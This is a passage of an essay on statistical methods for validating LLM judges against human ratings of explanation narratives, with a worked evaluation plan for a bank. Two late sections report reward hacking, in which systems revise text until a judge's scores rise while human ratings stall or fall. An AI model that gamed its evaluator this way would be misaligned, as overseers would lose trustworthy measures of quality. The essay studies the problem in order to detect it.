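| | Eight good narratives | Wrong number | Reversed effect | Percentage agreement | Kappa | Rank correlation |
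|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 4 each | 3 | 2 | | | |
| Judge A | 4 each | 4 | 4 | 80% | 0 | undefined |
| Judge B | 3 each | 2 | 1 | 0% | −0.10 | 1 |

Judge A has the higher percentage agreement, but it cannot distinguish false narratives from true ones. It always answers 4, which matches this reader 80% of the time by chance, so its kappa is zero. Judge B identifies both faulty narratives and has a perfect rank correlation with the reader, but rank correlation does not measure how strictly a judge grades. None of judge B's grades reaches 4, so a team that published only narratives it graded 4 or higher would publish none.

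*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) includes a judge similar to judge A. Twelve people with a software background read 24 explanations of why a program had failed a test, and passed or failed each one on four criteria. Three language models did the same. On actionability, Grok-4.1-fast agreed with 90.3% of the human labels, but it passed every explanation and 90.3% of the human labels were passes, so its kappa is zero. Calculated the same way from the published pass rates, the kappas for all 12 combinations of judge and criterion lie between −0.02 and 0.16. These kappas do not support the paper's claim that the judges are a reliable proxy on three of the four criteria.

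They do not show that the judges were bad, either. The figures for those three criteria imply that at least half of the participants passed all 24 explanations, so there was no clear failure for a judge to catch. A validation set needs some explanations that people reject. Elsewhere in the study, where the explanations varied more, higher scores did go with more successful repairs. When DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired programs with the help of its own explanations, 89.1% of repairs in the top-scoring quarter passed the test, compared with 34.1% in the bottom quarter. Some of that gap may exist because some bugs are easier both to explain and to repair.

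### Single explanations and averages

The right statistic depends on what the team will do with the proxy. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses. In content filtering, the judge decides which individual outputs to allow, so it must agree with people on each one. In prevalence estimation, the judge estimates what share of a system's outputs have some property, so only that share has to be right.

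A judge can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose two prompts each produce 100 narratives, and readers find 80 of prompt A's and 60 of prompt B's acceptable. Judge C wrongly rejects 25 of A's acceptable narratives, perhaps because they are short, but gets every other verdict right. Judge D gets a fifth of its verdicts wrong, at random.

| | Accepted from prompt A | Accepted from prompt B | Same verdict as readers |
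|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 80 | 60 | |
| Judge C | 55 | 60 | 87.5% |
| Judge D | 68 | 56 | 80% |

Judge C agrees with readers more often but picks the wrong prompt. Judge D errs about equally often on both prompts, so its errors shrink the gap between them from 20 narratives to 12 but don't reverse it. A bank deciding which narratives to show customers would prefer C, while a team choosing a prompt would prefer D.

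Item-level agreement is evidence for decisions about single explanations, while method-level agreement, which compares averages, is evidence for choosing between prompts or explanation methods. The sample size in a test of method-level agreement is the number of methods, so a thousand narratives from two prompts still provide only one comparison.

### The agreement ceiling

People disagree with one another, so a proxy can't agree with all of them. A proxy that reaches a kappa of 0.5 with people is poor if they reach 0.9 with each other, but if they reach only 0.5, it agrees with them about as well as another person would. Chen, Zhong and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-4 as a simulated participant and found that it agreed with people almost as much as they agreed with each other.

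In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with human raters. They built AI agents that explain what each component of a small neural network does and what task the whole network performs. Two people and two language models rated the agents' explanations for ten tasks, including 68 explanations of components.

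| What they rated | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of components | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Descriptions of the whole task | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The models come closer to the human level on components, where they reach 92% of it, than on tasks, where they reach 83%, although the last column alone makes them look better at judging task descriptions. The comparison is slightly uneven because Khan and colleagues measured the second kappa between the lower of the two models' scores and the lower of the two people's scores.

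A fair report uses the same items and the same statistic for both figures, and says whether it compares the proxy with single people or with an average. The last point can change the verdict. If two readers' ratings correlate at r, and their differences are pure noise, then a proxy that knew their shared opinion exactly would have a correlation of √r with one reader. With the average of k readers, it would have

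√( kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) )

When r is 0.5, this gives a maximum correlation of 0.71 with one reader, 0.82 with the average of two and 0.99 with the average of 48. A correlation of 0.7 is therefore nearly the best possible with a single reader but unremarkable with the average of a large group. A very good proxy can also agree with people more than another human rater would, because it can match their shared opinion without any one person's noise.

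### When readers disagree for good reason

That formula treats every disagreement as noise, but people can also disagree because a criterion is vague or because more than one rating can be correct for an item. Guerdan and colleagues call such rating tasks indeterminate. Validation usually reduces several human ratings per item to one "gold label", often by majority vote, yet an item in such a task may have no single correct label.

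Making people choose one answer can also make a judge appear to disagree with them when it doesn't. Suppose ten readers must say whether a narrative contains an unsupported assumption. Three think the answer is clearly yes, three think it is clearly no, and four think either answer is reasonable. If those four all choose "no", the gold label is "no" by seven votes to three. Now suppose a judge, run many times, would rate the answer as clearly yes, clearly no, or reasonable either way in the same proportions, but says "yes" whenever either answer is reasonable. Its majority answer is "yes", so the validation records a disagreement even though the judge and the readers differ only in how they break ties. A team that picks the judge with the highest agreement may therefore be picking the one that breaks ties as its readers do.

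Guerdan and colleagues propose *response sets*, in which raters select every answer they consider reasonable. A simpler fix is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. In an experiment with five commercial language models that rated the toxicity of online comments, the judge selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for more than one reasonable answer. The question "Is this explanation clear?" leaves at least as much room for interpretation as a question about toxicity.

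Readers can also disagree because they belong to groups with different needs or knowledge. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) simulated annotators from a larger and a smaller group with opposing views. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed their test for replacing an annotator, although it did not represent the smaller group. A judge could likewise fail to represent AI experts in a pool made up mainly of laypeople, since the two groups gave different ratings in the study by Feustel, Rach and colleagues. Omar and colleagues suggest testing the judge separately within each group when the annotations record which group each annotator belongs to.

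### Many ratings of a few explanations

XAI-ARENA's correlation of 0.693 with human ratings pools eight qualities of only four explanations. Such a figure can be high even if the judge gets the explanations in the wrong order every time. The following ratings are invented:

| Quality | Readers' ratings of explanations 1 to 4 | Judge's ratings of explanations 1 to 4 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
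| Clarity | 5.8, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 | 6.1, 6.0, 5.9, 5.8 | −1 |
| Adequacy | 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 | 4.3, 4.2, 4.1, 4.0 | −1 |
| Actionability | 2.5, 2.6, 2.7, 2.8 | 2.8, 2.7, 2.6, 2.5 | −1 |
| All 12 pairs together | | | 0.79 |

The judge reverses the readers' order on every quality, so a team that trusted it would always choose the worst explanation. The pooled correlation is high because both the judge and the readers tend to score explanations higher for clarity than for actionability. With eight qualities built in this way, the pooled correlation would rise to 0.97. Subtracting each quality's average before pooling would remove this effect and give a correlation of −1 here.

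Differences between qualities were large in XAI-ARENA too. Over all the text explanations it graded, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. The correlations for single qualities show how much the pooled figure conceals:

| Quality | Rank correlation between judge and participants |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | 1.000 |
| Transparency | 1.000 |
| Faithfulness | 0.800 |
| Interpretability | 0.632 |
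| Clarity | 0.389 |
| Trust calibration | 0.200 |
| Actionability | −0.894 |

The correlation for actionability is the lowest possible given two tied pairs in one side's averages. A company using the judge to choose the explanation that best helps customers take the next step would have chosen from those participants rated lowest.

But with so few explanations, luck could produce any one of these values. Four items without ties can be ranked in 24 orders, so a judge that guesses has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human order perfectly, and the same chance of reversing it. If the eight qualities were independent, the chance of at least one perfect match would be 29%. The chance of at least two would be only about 4%, so luck probably doesn't explain all of the agreement. However, ratings of different qualities tend to rise and fall together, so the real chance of several lucky matches is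 higher. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call the separate correlations exploratory.

With three explanations, as in some of the simulations by Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, a random ranking has a 1 in 6 chance of matching the human order exactly. The chance falls to 1 in 120 with five explanations and 1 in 720 with six. Recruiting more participants makes the human order more certain but no harder to guess.

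### Five validations from 2026

Two more studies show how much the human checking behind the word "validated" can vary. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had language models classify images and explain their answers, and a GPT-5 model graded the explanations. Three researchers checked the grades on 192 explanations, with two of them rating each one. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe what individual features inside a model respond to, and GPT-4.1-mini scored how closely each description matched a reference description. One person checked the scores by comparing 100 pairs of descriptions and marking the better one in each pair or a tie.

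| Study | Raters | Items | Agreement between judge and people | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues | 48 participants | 4 explanations, 8 qualities | Rank correlation 0.693, pooled | Not given |
| Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues | 3 researchers | 192 explanations, 9 criteria | Rank correlation 0.234 to 0.741 | Not given |
| Porbeck and colleagues | 12 participants | 24 explanations, 4 criteria | 58% to 88% of labels, averaged over three judges | Unanimous on 0% to 42% of explanations |
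| Khan and colleagues | 2 people | 68 explanations of components, plus task descriptions | Kappa 0.76 and 0.80 | Kappa 0.83 and 0.96 |
| Li and colleagues | 1 person | 100 pairs | 64% exact agreement | Impossible with one rater |

The results in the fourth column cannot be ranked against each other because they use different statistics on different kinds of rating. Only Khan and colleagues give the human level in the same statistic as their result, so theirs is the easiest to interpret.

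The lack of a measure of how well people agree with each other matters most for Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues. Their lowest correlation, 0.234, was for whether an explanation gives the right number of objects in the image. The judge may have been bad at this, or the criterion may have been unclear, and they say the researchers found it hard to apply consistently. For conciseness, the correlation was 0.498, although the judge's grades were only 0.2 points away from the researchers' on average. Nearly every explanation scored close to 5 out of 5, so there was little ranking for the judge to reproduce. The modest correlation therefore understates how closely the judge agreed with the researchers, which is the reverse of XAI-ARENA's problem.

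Partial credit can also make a judge seem to agree with people more than it does. Li and colleagues report 81.25% agreement between their judge and people, but this figure counts some near misses as half or three quarters correct, such as when the person called two descriptions equal and the judge scored one slightly higher. Exact agreement was 64%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 54% to 73% because the sample had only 100 pairs. The judge and the person preferred opposite descriptions in only three pairs, so most disagreements were about whether there was any difference. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues use a similar measure that awards 0.75 for a grade one point away from a person's. If all the human grades were between 3 and 5, a judge that always answered 4 would score at least 0.75 on this measure.

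### The alternative annotator test

None of these statistics says how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace that question with one that has a yes-or-no answer: does the judge represent the group of annotators about as well as one of its own members does? Their test needs at least three annotators and, as a rule, 50 to 100 items. For narratives that readers label acceptable or unacceptable, it works like this:

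1. Set reader 1 aside. For each narrative, find the share of the other readers who chose the judge's label, and the share who chose reader 1's label.
2. Give the judge a point if its share is at least as large as reader 1's. Give reader 1 a point if the opposite holds. When the shares are equal, both get a point.
3. Divide each total by the number of narratives. This gives the judge's score, J, and the reader's score, H.
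4. Test whether J is greater than H − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. The test statistic is t = (H − J − ε) / (s/√n), where s is the standard deviation of the difference in points and n is the number of narratives. The judge wins against reader 1 if t is far enough below zero.
5. Repeat the procedure for every other reader, with a correction for running several tests at once.
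6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the readers.

Suppose that out of 100 narratives, the judge is closer to the other readers on 12, reader 1 is closer on 15, and they tie on 73. Then J is 0.85, H is 0.88 and s is about 0.52. With an ε of 0.1, t is (0.03 − 0.1)/0.052, or about −1.3, so the judge does not win. Raising ε to 0.2 lowers t to about −3.3, and the judge wins easily.

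Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more to hire. The same ratings could therefore justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker. That is reasonable as a judgement about cost, but readers learn little from being told that a proxy passed the test unless the team also gives its ε.

They tried six language models on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with some prompting method. Success often depended on the criterion. When the models assessed images of skin lesions, all of them passed on colour but struggled with shape. When they rated summaries, most passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. A team should therefore run the test separately for each quality the judge will grade. Of the five validations in the table, only the one by Quiles-Ramírez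 and colleagues had enough raters and items to do so.

The test also requires each annotator to label many of the same items, which rarely happens in crowdsourced studies. Omar and colleagues removed this requirement in November 2026. Their version repeatedly draws a random sample of items, with three human ratings for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's. It then compares agreement within the mixed panels to agreement within the all-human panels, using Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters. The judge passes if it reliably increases disagreement by less than 10%.

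For example, people who rated summaries had an agreement of 0.60, so their disagreement was 0.40. A judge is allowed to add 0.04 to that disagreement, so agreement in the mixed panels must stay above 0.56. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.65, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54.

The allowance grows with human disagreement, so a judge that answers at random can pass the test when people hardly agree. In simulations this happened only when human agreement was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The individual raters in the study by Feustel and colleagues agreed too little about factual correctness to meet that threshold.

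One dataset consists of images with known labels, which allowed a check against the truth. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

### How often judges pass

Whether language models can stand in for human raters depends on the task, so no single result settles the question. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 language models with human annotations from 20 datasets, which they call JUDGE-BENCH. Agreement varied widely across datasets, depending on the property the models judged, whether the human raters were experts, and whether a person or a model had written the text.

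The variation in that study persists with newer models. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including several from 2026, on another 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%), or in 95 (47%) when each used its best prompt. Every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasiveness, which is close to what a preference study of narratives measures. People's agreement on persuasiveness was 0.31, and it fell to 0.18 or lower whichever judge was used. A judge's success with summaries or reviews therefore doesn't show that it will agree with readers about explanations.

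Omar and colleagues also point out that no test based on human annotations can detect a bias that the annotators share with the judge. For example, if they share a bias toward treating a lack of savings as harmful to a loan application, both will approve a narrative that presents it as harmful, even when it counted in the applicant's favor in the model's prediction. The judge will then pass the test despite the error.

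## How many human judgements a proxy still needs

Validating a proxy takes some of the human effort it was meant to save. A team that collects 200 ratings to test its LLM judge could instead use them to estimate directly how clear readers find its narratives. The judge is worth having only if it lets the team learn more than it could from those ratings alone.

### Correcting the judge's average

*Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that combines a few human ratings with many automatic ones. Suppose a bank has 2,200 narratives about loan decisions. An LLM judge grades all of them for clarity from 1 to 5, and people rate a random 200.

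1. For the 2,000 narratives that nobody rated, the judge's average grade is 4.2.
2. For the other 200, the judge's average is 4.1 and people's is 3.7, so the judge is too generous by 0.4 on average.
3. Subtracting 0.4 from 4.2 gives a corrected average of 3.8.

The result is a little higher than people's own average of 3.7 because the sample happened to contain slightly worse narratives than the rest, going by the judge's grades. As a formula:

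estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first sum covers the N narratives that have only a judge's grade, f. The second covers the n narratives that also have a human rating, y. However biased the judge is, the estimate is right on average as long as people rate a random sample. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give its variance:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

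Having the judge grade more narratives shrinks the first term at little cost, but shrinking the second takes more human ratings. The second term depends on how much the judge's error varies, not on its average size. If the judge always scored exactly 0.4 too high, one human rating would be enough to correct it.

With a poor judge, the errors can vary more than the human ratings themselves, and the correction then does more harm than good. A later version of the method therefore gives the judge's grades a weight, λ:

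estimate = ȳ + λ (average f of the unrated narratives − average f of the rated ones)

Here ȳ is people's average. A λ of 0 ignores the judge, and a λ of 1 gives the first formula. The best weight is Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)], which reduces the variance to

variance = [Var(y)/n] × [1 − r² × N/(N + n)]

where r is the correlation between the judge's grades and people's ratings of individual narratives. When N is much larger than n, the last fraction is close to 1, so the human sample is worth 1/(1 − r²) times its size.

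| r | Value of each human rating | What 200 ratings are worth | The same, with only 2,000 unrated narratives | Ratings needed to match 200 without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 267 | 259 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 392 | 361 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1,053 | 759 | 38 |

The gain from adding a proxy is modest unless it correlates highly with human judgements. In the study by Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues, the correlations between the judge and the researchers ran from 0.234 to 0.741, depending on the criterion. If we treat these rank correlations as ordinary ones, 200 human ratings combined with the proxy would be as informative as about 210 to 440 human ratings alone. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences between chatbot answers in 68.34% of comparisons. If each side wins half the time and the errors are balanced,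 that is a correlation of 0.37, and 200 human choices combined with the proxy would be as informative as 231 alone.

A judge that reliably ranks narratives in the wrong order would help as much as one that ranks them correctly, because the formula squares r and the best weight becomes negative. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) describes this as an advantage over using a metric alone.

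One reader for each of 200 narratives gives a better estimate of an average than four readers for each of 50, because the larger set represents the whole collection better. Tests of the judge itself, such as the alternative annotator test, need several readers per narrative, so a team that wants both has to divide its budget.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the savings are often limited to half of the human labels. Their result has these conditions:

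- People give each output a yes-or-no verdict, such as acceptable or unacceptable, and so does the judge.
- People label a random sample of the outputs.
- The method of combining the labels is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average.
- The judge agrees with people at least half of the time, but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds.

Under these conditions r² is at most 0.5, so using the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels, however many outputs it grades. Dorner and colleagues also show that no unbiased method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best weight in this setting.

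Suppose people accept 90 of every 100 narratives and the judge agrees with them on 90. The judge then makes as many mistakes as there are bad narratives. The kind of mistake determines how much it helps:

| The judge's ten mistakes | r² | What 200 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| It rejects ten good narratives | 0.44 | 360 |
| It rejects five good ones and accepts five bad ones | 0.20 | 249 |
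| It accepts all ten bad ones | Undefined, because it accepts everything | 200 |

All three judges have 90% agreement, but none doubles the value of the labels. Doubling it also becomes harder as generators improve. A judge with 85% agreement might more than double the value of labels for a generator that people accept 70% of the time, but it cannot do so if they accept the generator 90% of the time.

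The limit does not apply to a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the system it grades. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, with ε below 1, the maximum gain is 2/ε. For a generator that fails on 20% of narratives and a judge that errs on 5%, ε is 0.25 and the maximum is 8. The actual gain would be smaller. If the judge's errors were split evenly between passing bad narratives and failing good ones, it would be about 3.5.

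A proxy has the best chance of a large gain on criteria that a program can check, because checking a stated sign against a SHAP table is much easier than writing a good narrative. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, GPT-4o-mini got 28.8% of signs wrong, while the model that extracted the claims made mistakes in about 0.6% of entries. If the 0.6% rate applies to signs, ε is about 0.02 and the maximum gain is nearly 100. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got only 1.4% of signs wrong, the maximum is below 5. So even with a good extractor, measuring the rare errors of the best generators takes a fair number of human checks.

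In tests with models from 2024, adding GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers never helped as much as doubling the number of expert labels. On multiple-choice exam questions, the gain was more than twofold only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped, but the gain stayed below twofold when the judge was weaker than the system it graded. Today's judges are better, but so are the systems they grade, and the limit depends on how the two compare.

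Using no human labels is riskier still. If a judge agrees with people on a share a of a generator's outputs, its estimate of that generator's acceptance rate can be off by up to 1 − a in either direction. A judge with 90% agreement can therefore rank two generators in the wrong order unless their true acceptance rates differ by more than 20 percentage points. The judge's bias can also change from one generator to the next, so each generator needs its own human labels.

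### Choosing what people rate

To compare two generators, a team should have both explain the same predictions, so that it can estimate the average difference directly. The relevant r is then the correlation between differences in human ratings and differences in the judge's grades. Gao and colleagues show that with plenty of automatic scores, the share of human ratings saved is about r². On six machine-translation datasets, evaluating the systems on different inputs instead of the same ones raised the variance of comparisons based only on human ratings by 16% to 181% on average.

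Without human scores, one metric based on a language model gave narrow 95% confidence intervals that contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding human scores brought this close to 95%, with intervals still narrower than those from human scores alone.

A simpler method uses the judge only to choose the sample. The team sorts the narratives into groups by the judge's grade, has people rate the same proportion of each group, and averages the human ratings, weighting each group by its size. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on three datasets of human preferences. The squared error was 7% to 62% higher without the groups. With ten groups, even the best possible linear correction would have reduced the error by only another 1% to 3.5%. Small budgets require fewer groups. With a budget of 100 labels, using ten groups for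 each of four types of task would leave most groups with two labels.

When nobody knows whether an automatic scorer's confidence is justified, it is safer to sample every group of items in proportion to its size than to send people mainly the items the scorer is unsure about. When Liu and colleagues focused on the uncertain items for 19 question-answering systems, the effect on squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the scorer was almost certain that one group of answers had support in their cited sources, so the method cut the human labels for that group from 25 to five, but 23% of those answers lacked support.

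The team should also decide the number of ratings in advance. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that a confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed beforehand, so adding ratings until one generator wins would produce false winners. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind assume that earlier ratings do not influence which items people rate next. For small samples, Gao and colleagues suggest a permutation test, which compares the observed difference with the differences produced by randomly reversing the sign of each pair's difference.

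### When a validation expires

The 0.4 correction in the bank's example is specific to the narratives, readers and version of the judge used to measure it. If any of these changes, the average gap may change too, and having the judge grade more narratives won't reveal the change. Suppose an updated judge scores narratives only 0.1 too high on average. Subtracting the old 0.4 would then make every estimate 0.3 too low.

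Moving to a new domain can change the gap even if the judge stays the same. Explingo's grader, for example, did well in testing but failed on the narratives about PDF malware. The bank would need new ratings if it moved from loans to insurance claims.

Feustel and colleagues found that experts and laypeople gave different accuracy ratings to the same replies, so a correction based on loan officers' ratings may not suit applicants. When the audience changes, the bank can keep the judge's grades, but it has to collect ratings from the new audience.

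An updated judge may not need any new human ratings. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, five language models extracted the claims from the same 100 narratives. Averaged over repeated runs, the measured rank accuracy was 86.3% with Llama 3.3 70B and 91.1% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A team that switched from Llama to DeepSeek would see an improvement of nearly five points on the same narratives. The human ratings of old narratives remain valid, so the team can grade those narratives with the new judge and recalculate the gap between its grades and the human ratings. This works only if the team has not already used the same ratings to adjust the new judge's prompt.

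### Revising narratives until the checker is satisfied

A score validated on ordinary narratives may also stop tracking quality once a system revises its text until the score is high.

The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* makes such revisions automatically:

1. A language model called the Narrator writes about the four features with the largest SHAP values.
2. An evaluator checks the ranks, signs and values in the text, using a method adapted from Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues.
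3. In some versions, a critic turns the errors into instructions, such as to reverse a direction.
4. The Narrator revises the text, and the process repeats until the evaluator finds no errors or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

The researchers tested it on 100 predictions about football, credit, students' results, diabetes and strokes. They chose to start from the worst of four sets of narratives by an older DeepSeek model. The best version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no critic, reduced the number of narratives with detected errors from 30 to 3 after two revisions. Sign accuracy rose from 95.8% to 100%, and rank accuracy from 90.5% to 99.0%. When five models voted on what each narrative claimed, one narrative still had a detected error.

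Another version added an agent that suggested ways to make the text flow better. With Claude, this left 25 to 28 narratives with errors and lowered rank accuracy below 88%. The agent proposed grouping the helpful features, which changed their apparent order of importance. It also sometimes proposed reversing a feature's direction to fit common sense. A team that optimised only for a judge's opinion of style could lose accuracy in the same way without noticing.

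Much of the gain in faithfulness is probably real, because whether a sign matches the table is not a matter of judgement. But in the main experiments the same evaluator supplied both the feedback and the final score, and some revisions mainly made the text easier for it to process. One football narrative said that possession "slightly" improved the team's odds and that attempts gave a "minor" boost, which left their order unclear. The revised version called possession the "second most impactful" factor and fouls "the fourth factor". The researchers relied on the evaluator's scores and their own inspection, so their results don't show whether readers would find this clearer or find that it reads like a list.

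The system also never revises errors that the evaluator misses. If 32 narratives are faulty at the start and the evaluator misses one in 20, it flags about 30 and passes the other two. Once the system has reduced the flagged narratives to three, the two that passed make up a large part of the remaining errors. The paper leaves such cases out of its analysis, citing the earlier test in which the extraction method caught all 60 faulty narratives. That test used a different extraction model, and its texts had not been revised to satisfy that model.

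The evaluator also reported errors that weren't there. After up to nine revisions, 27 narratives across the five language models still had reported errors, but 23 of these reports were due to extraction mistakes. The true number of faulty narratives could therefore be higher or lower than the reported number.

An independent check would need an extraction model that took no part in the revisions. People should also compare a random sample of the finished narratives with their SHAP tables, including narratives that the system passed. If they check 100 of those and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. Readers should also compare the original and revised versions, without knowing which is which, to find out whether the revisions made them better or worse to read.

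### A judge's scores that rose while human ratings fell

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, measured what happens when a system optimises for a judge's opinion. GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays five times, while a second copy of the model graded each draft and suggested improvements. Three people graded each essay using the same written criteria. They saw the drafts in random order, and nobody graded two drafts from the same series of revisions.

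The judge and the people gave similar scores to the original essays. Over the revisions, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, but the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation, while human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off or fell. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was smaller with GPT-4, and people gave its later drafts higher scores. Both models are old, so current ones may behave differently.

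The judge's access to earlier drafts seems to have contributed to the inflated scores. When Pan and colleagues gave the same model a single essay with no history, its scores stayed close to people's. The gap between the judge's scores and people's also stopped being statistically significant when the writer and judge received different numbers of earlier drafts. This is somewhat reassuring about the narrative system, whose evaluator receives only the current text. But no writer in the essay experiment was revising to raise the single-essay judge's scores, and that judge might have become less accurate if its scores had guided the revisions.

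### A plan for comparing three generators

Suppose a bank wants to choose one of three generators to explain loan refusals to applicants. Each generator writes a narrative for each of 1,000 past refusals, making 3,000 narratives.

| Question | Method | Amount | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the narratives match their SHAP tables? | Extraction by a language model, then comparison by code | All 3,000 | For every new narrative |
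| Does the extraction miss errors? | Staff compare narratives that passed with their tables | 100 per generator | After a change of extractor, generator or type of loan |
| Which generator do applicants find clearest? | People rate some narratives, and an LLM judge grades all of them | 200 people, 600 ratings | For a new generator, domain or audience |
| Does the winner help applicants? | People do a task with or without its narratives | About 100 people per group | For a new task or audience, or a new credit model |
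| Has an update changed the judge? | The new judge grades the 600 narratives that people rated | No new ratings | At every update |

The bank should run the automatic check first and drop any generator that often gets directions wrong, so that it doesn't pay people to rate false narratives. If a generator revises its own text, the bank should use a different extraction model from the one that guided the revisions. The staff check of 300 narratives takes ten hours at two minutes each.

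To measure clarity, the bank draws 200 refusals at random and recruits 200 people who resemble its applicants. Each person reads the three narratives about one refusal, in random order, and rates the clarity of each from 1 to 5. If each person takes five minutes, the study costs about £260 before fees at the rate XAI-ARENA paid. The LLM judge should come from a model family that wrote none of the narratives, and it should grade them one at a time.

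Suppose the difference between a person's ratings of two narratives has a standard deviation of 1.2. With 200 people, the bank has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.27 points, after correcting for the three comparisons between generators. Adding the judge's grades for the other 800 refusals lowers this detectable difference to 0.25 points if the judge's differences correlate with people's at 0.5, and to 0.21 points if they correlate at 0.7.

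The bank shouldn't recruit fewer people in the hope of such a gain. If a pilot with 50 people found a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.68, so the judge might barely reduce the number of people needed.

For example, on the 200 sampled refusals, people might rate generator A 0.10 points higher than generator B, while the judge grades it 0.35 higher. On the other 800, the judge grades A 0.30 higher. With a weight of 0.5, the corrected difference is 0.10 + 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.35) = 0.075 points. At a correlation of 0.5, its confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.26, after allowing for the three comparisons. The judge alone would have favoured A, but the human ratings don't show that applicants find it clearer. The bank could therefore reasonably choose the generator with fewer errors or the lower price.

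The winner also needs a test of whether its narratives help people do a task. People could predict whether a change to an application would alter the credit model's decision, with one group reading the narratives and the other seeing only the application details. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% takes about 350 independent answers per group. If each person answers five questions and their answers are slightly correlated (0.1), each group needs about 490 answers, or roughly 100 people.

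After choosing a generator, the bank can monitor it by sorting its narratives into a few groups by the judge's grade and collecting 50 new human ratings a month, divided among the groups in proportion to their size. If the gap between the human ratings and the judge's grades has a standard deviation of 1 point, 50 ratings are enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.28 points. The bank could then detect that the judge's grades had become half a point too high, but it would need several months of ratings to detect a drift of 0.1 points.
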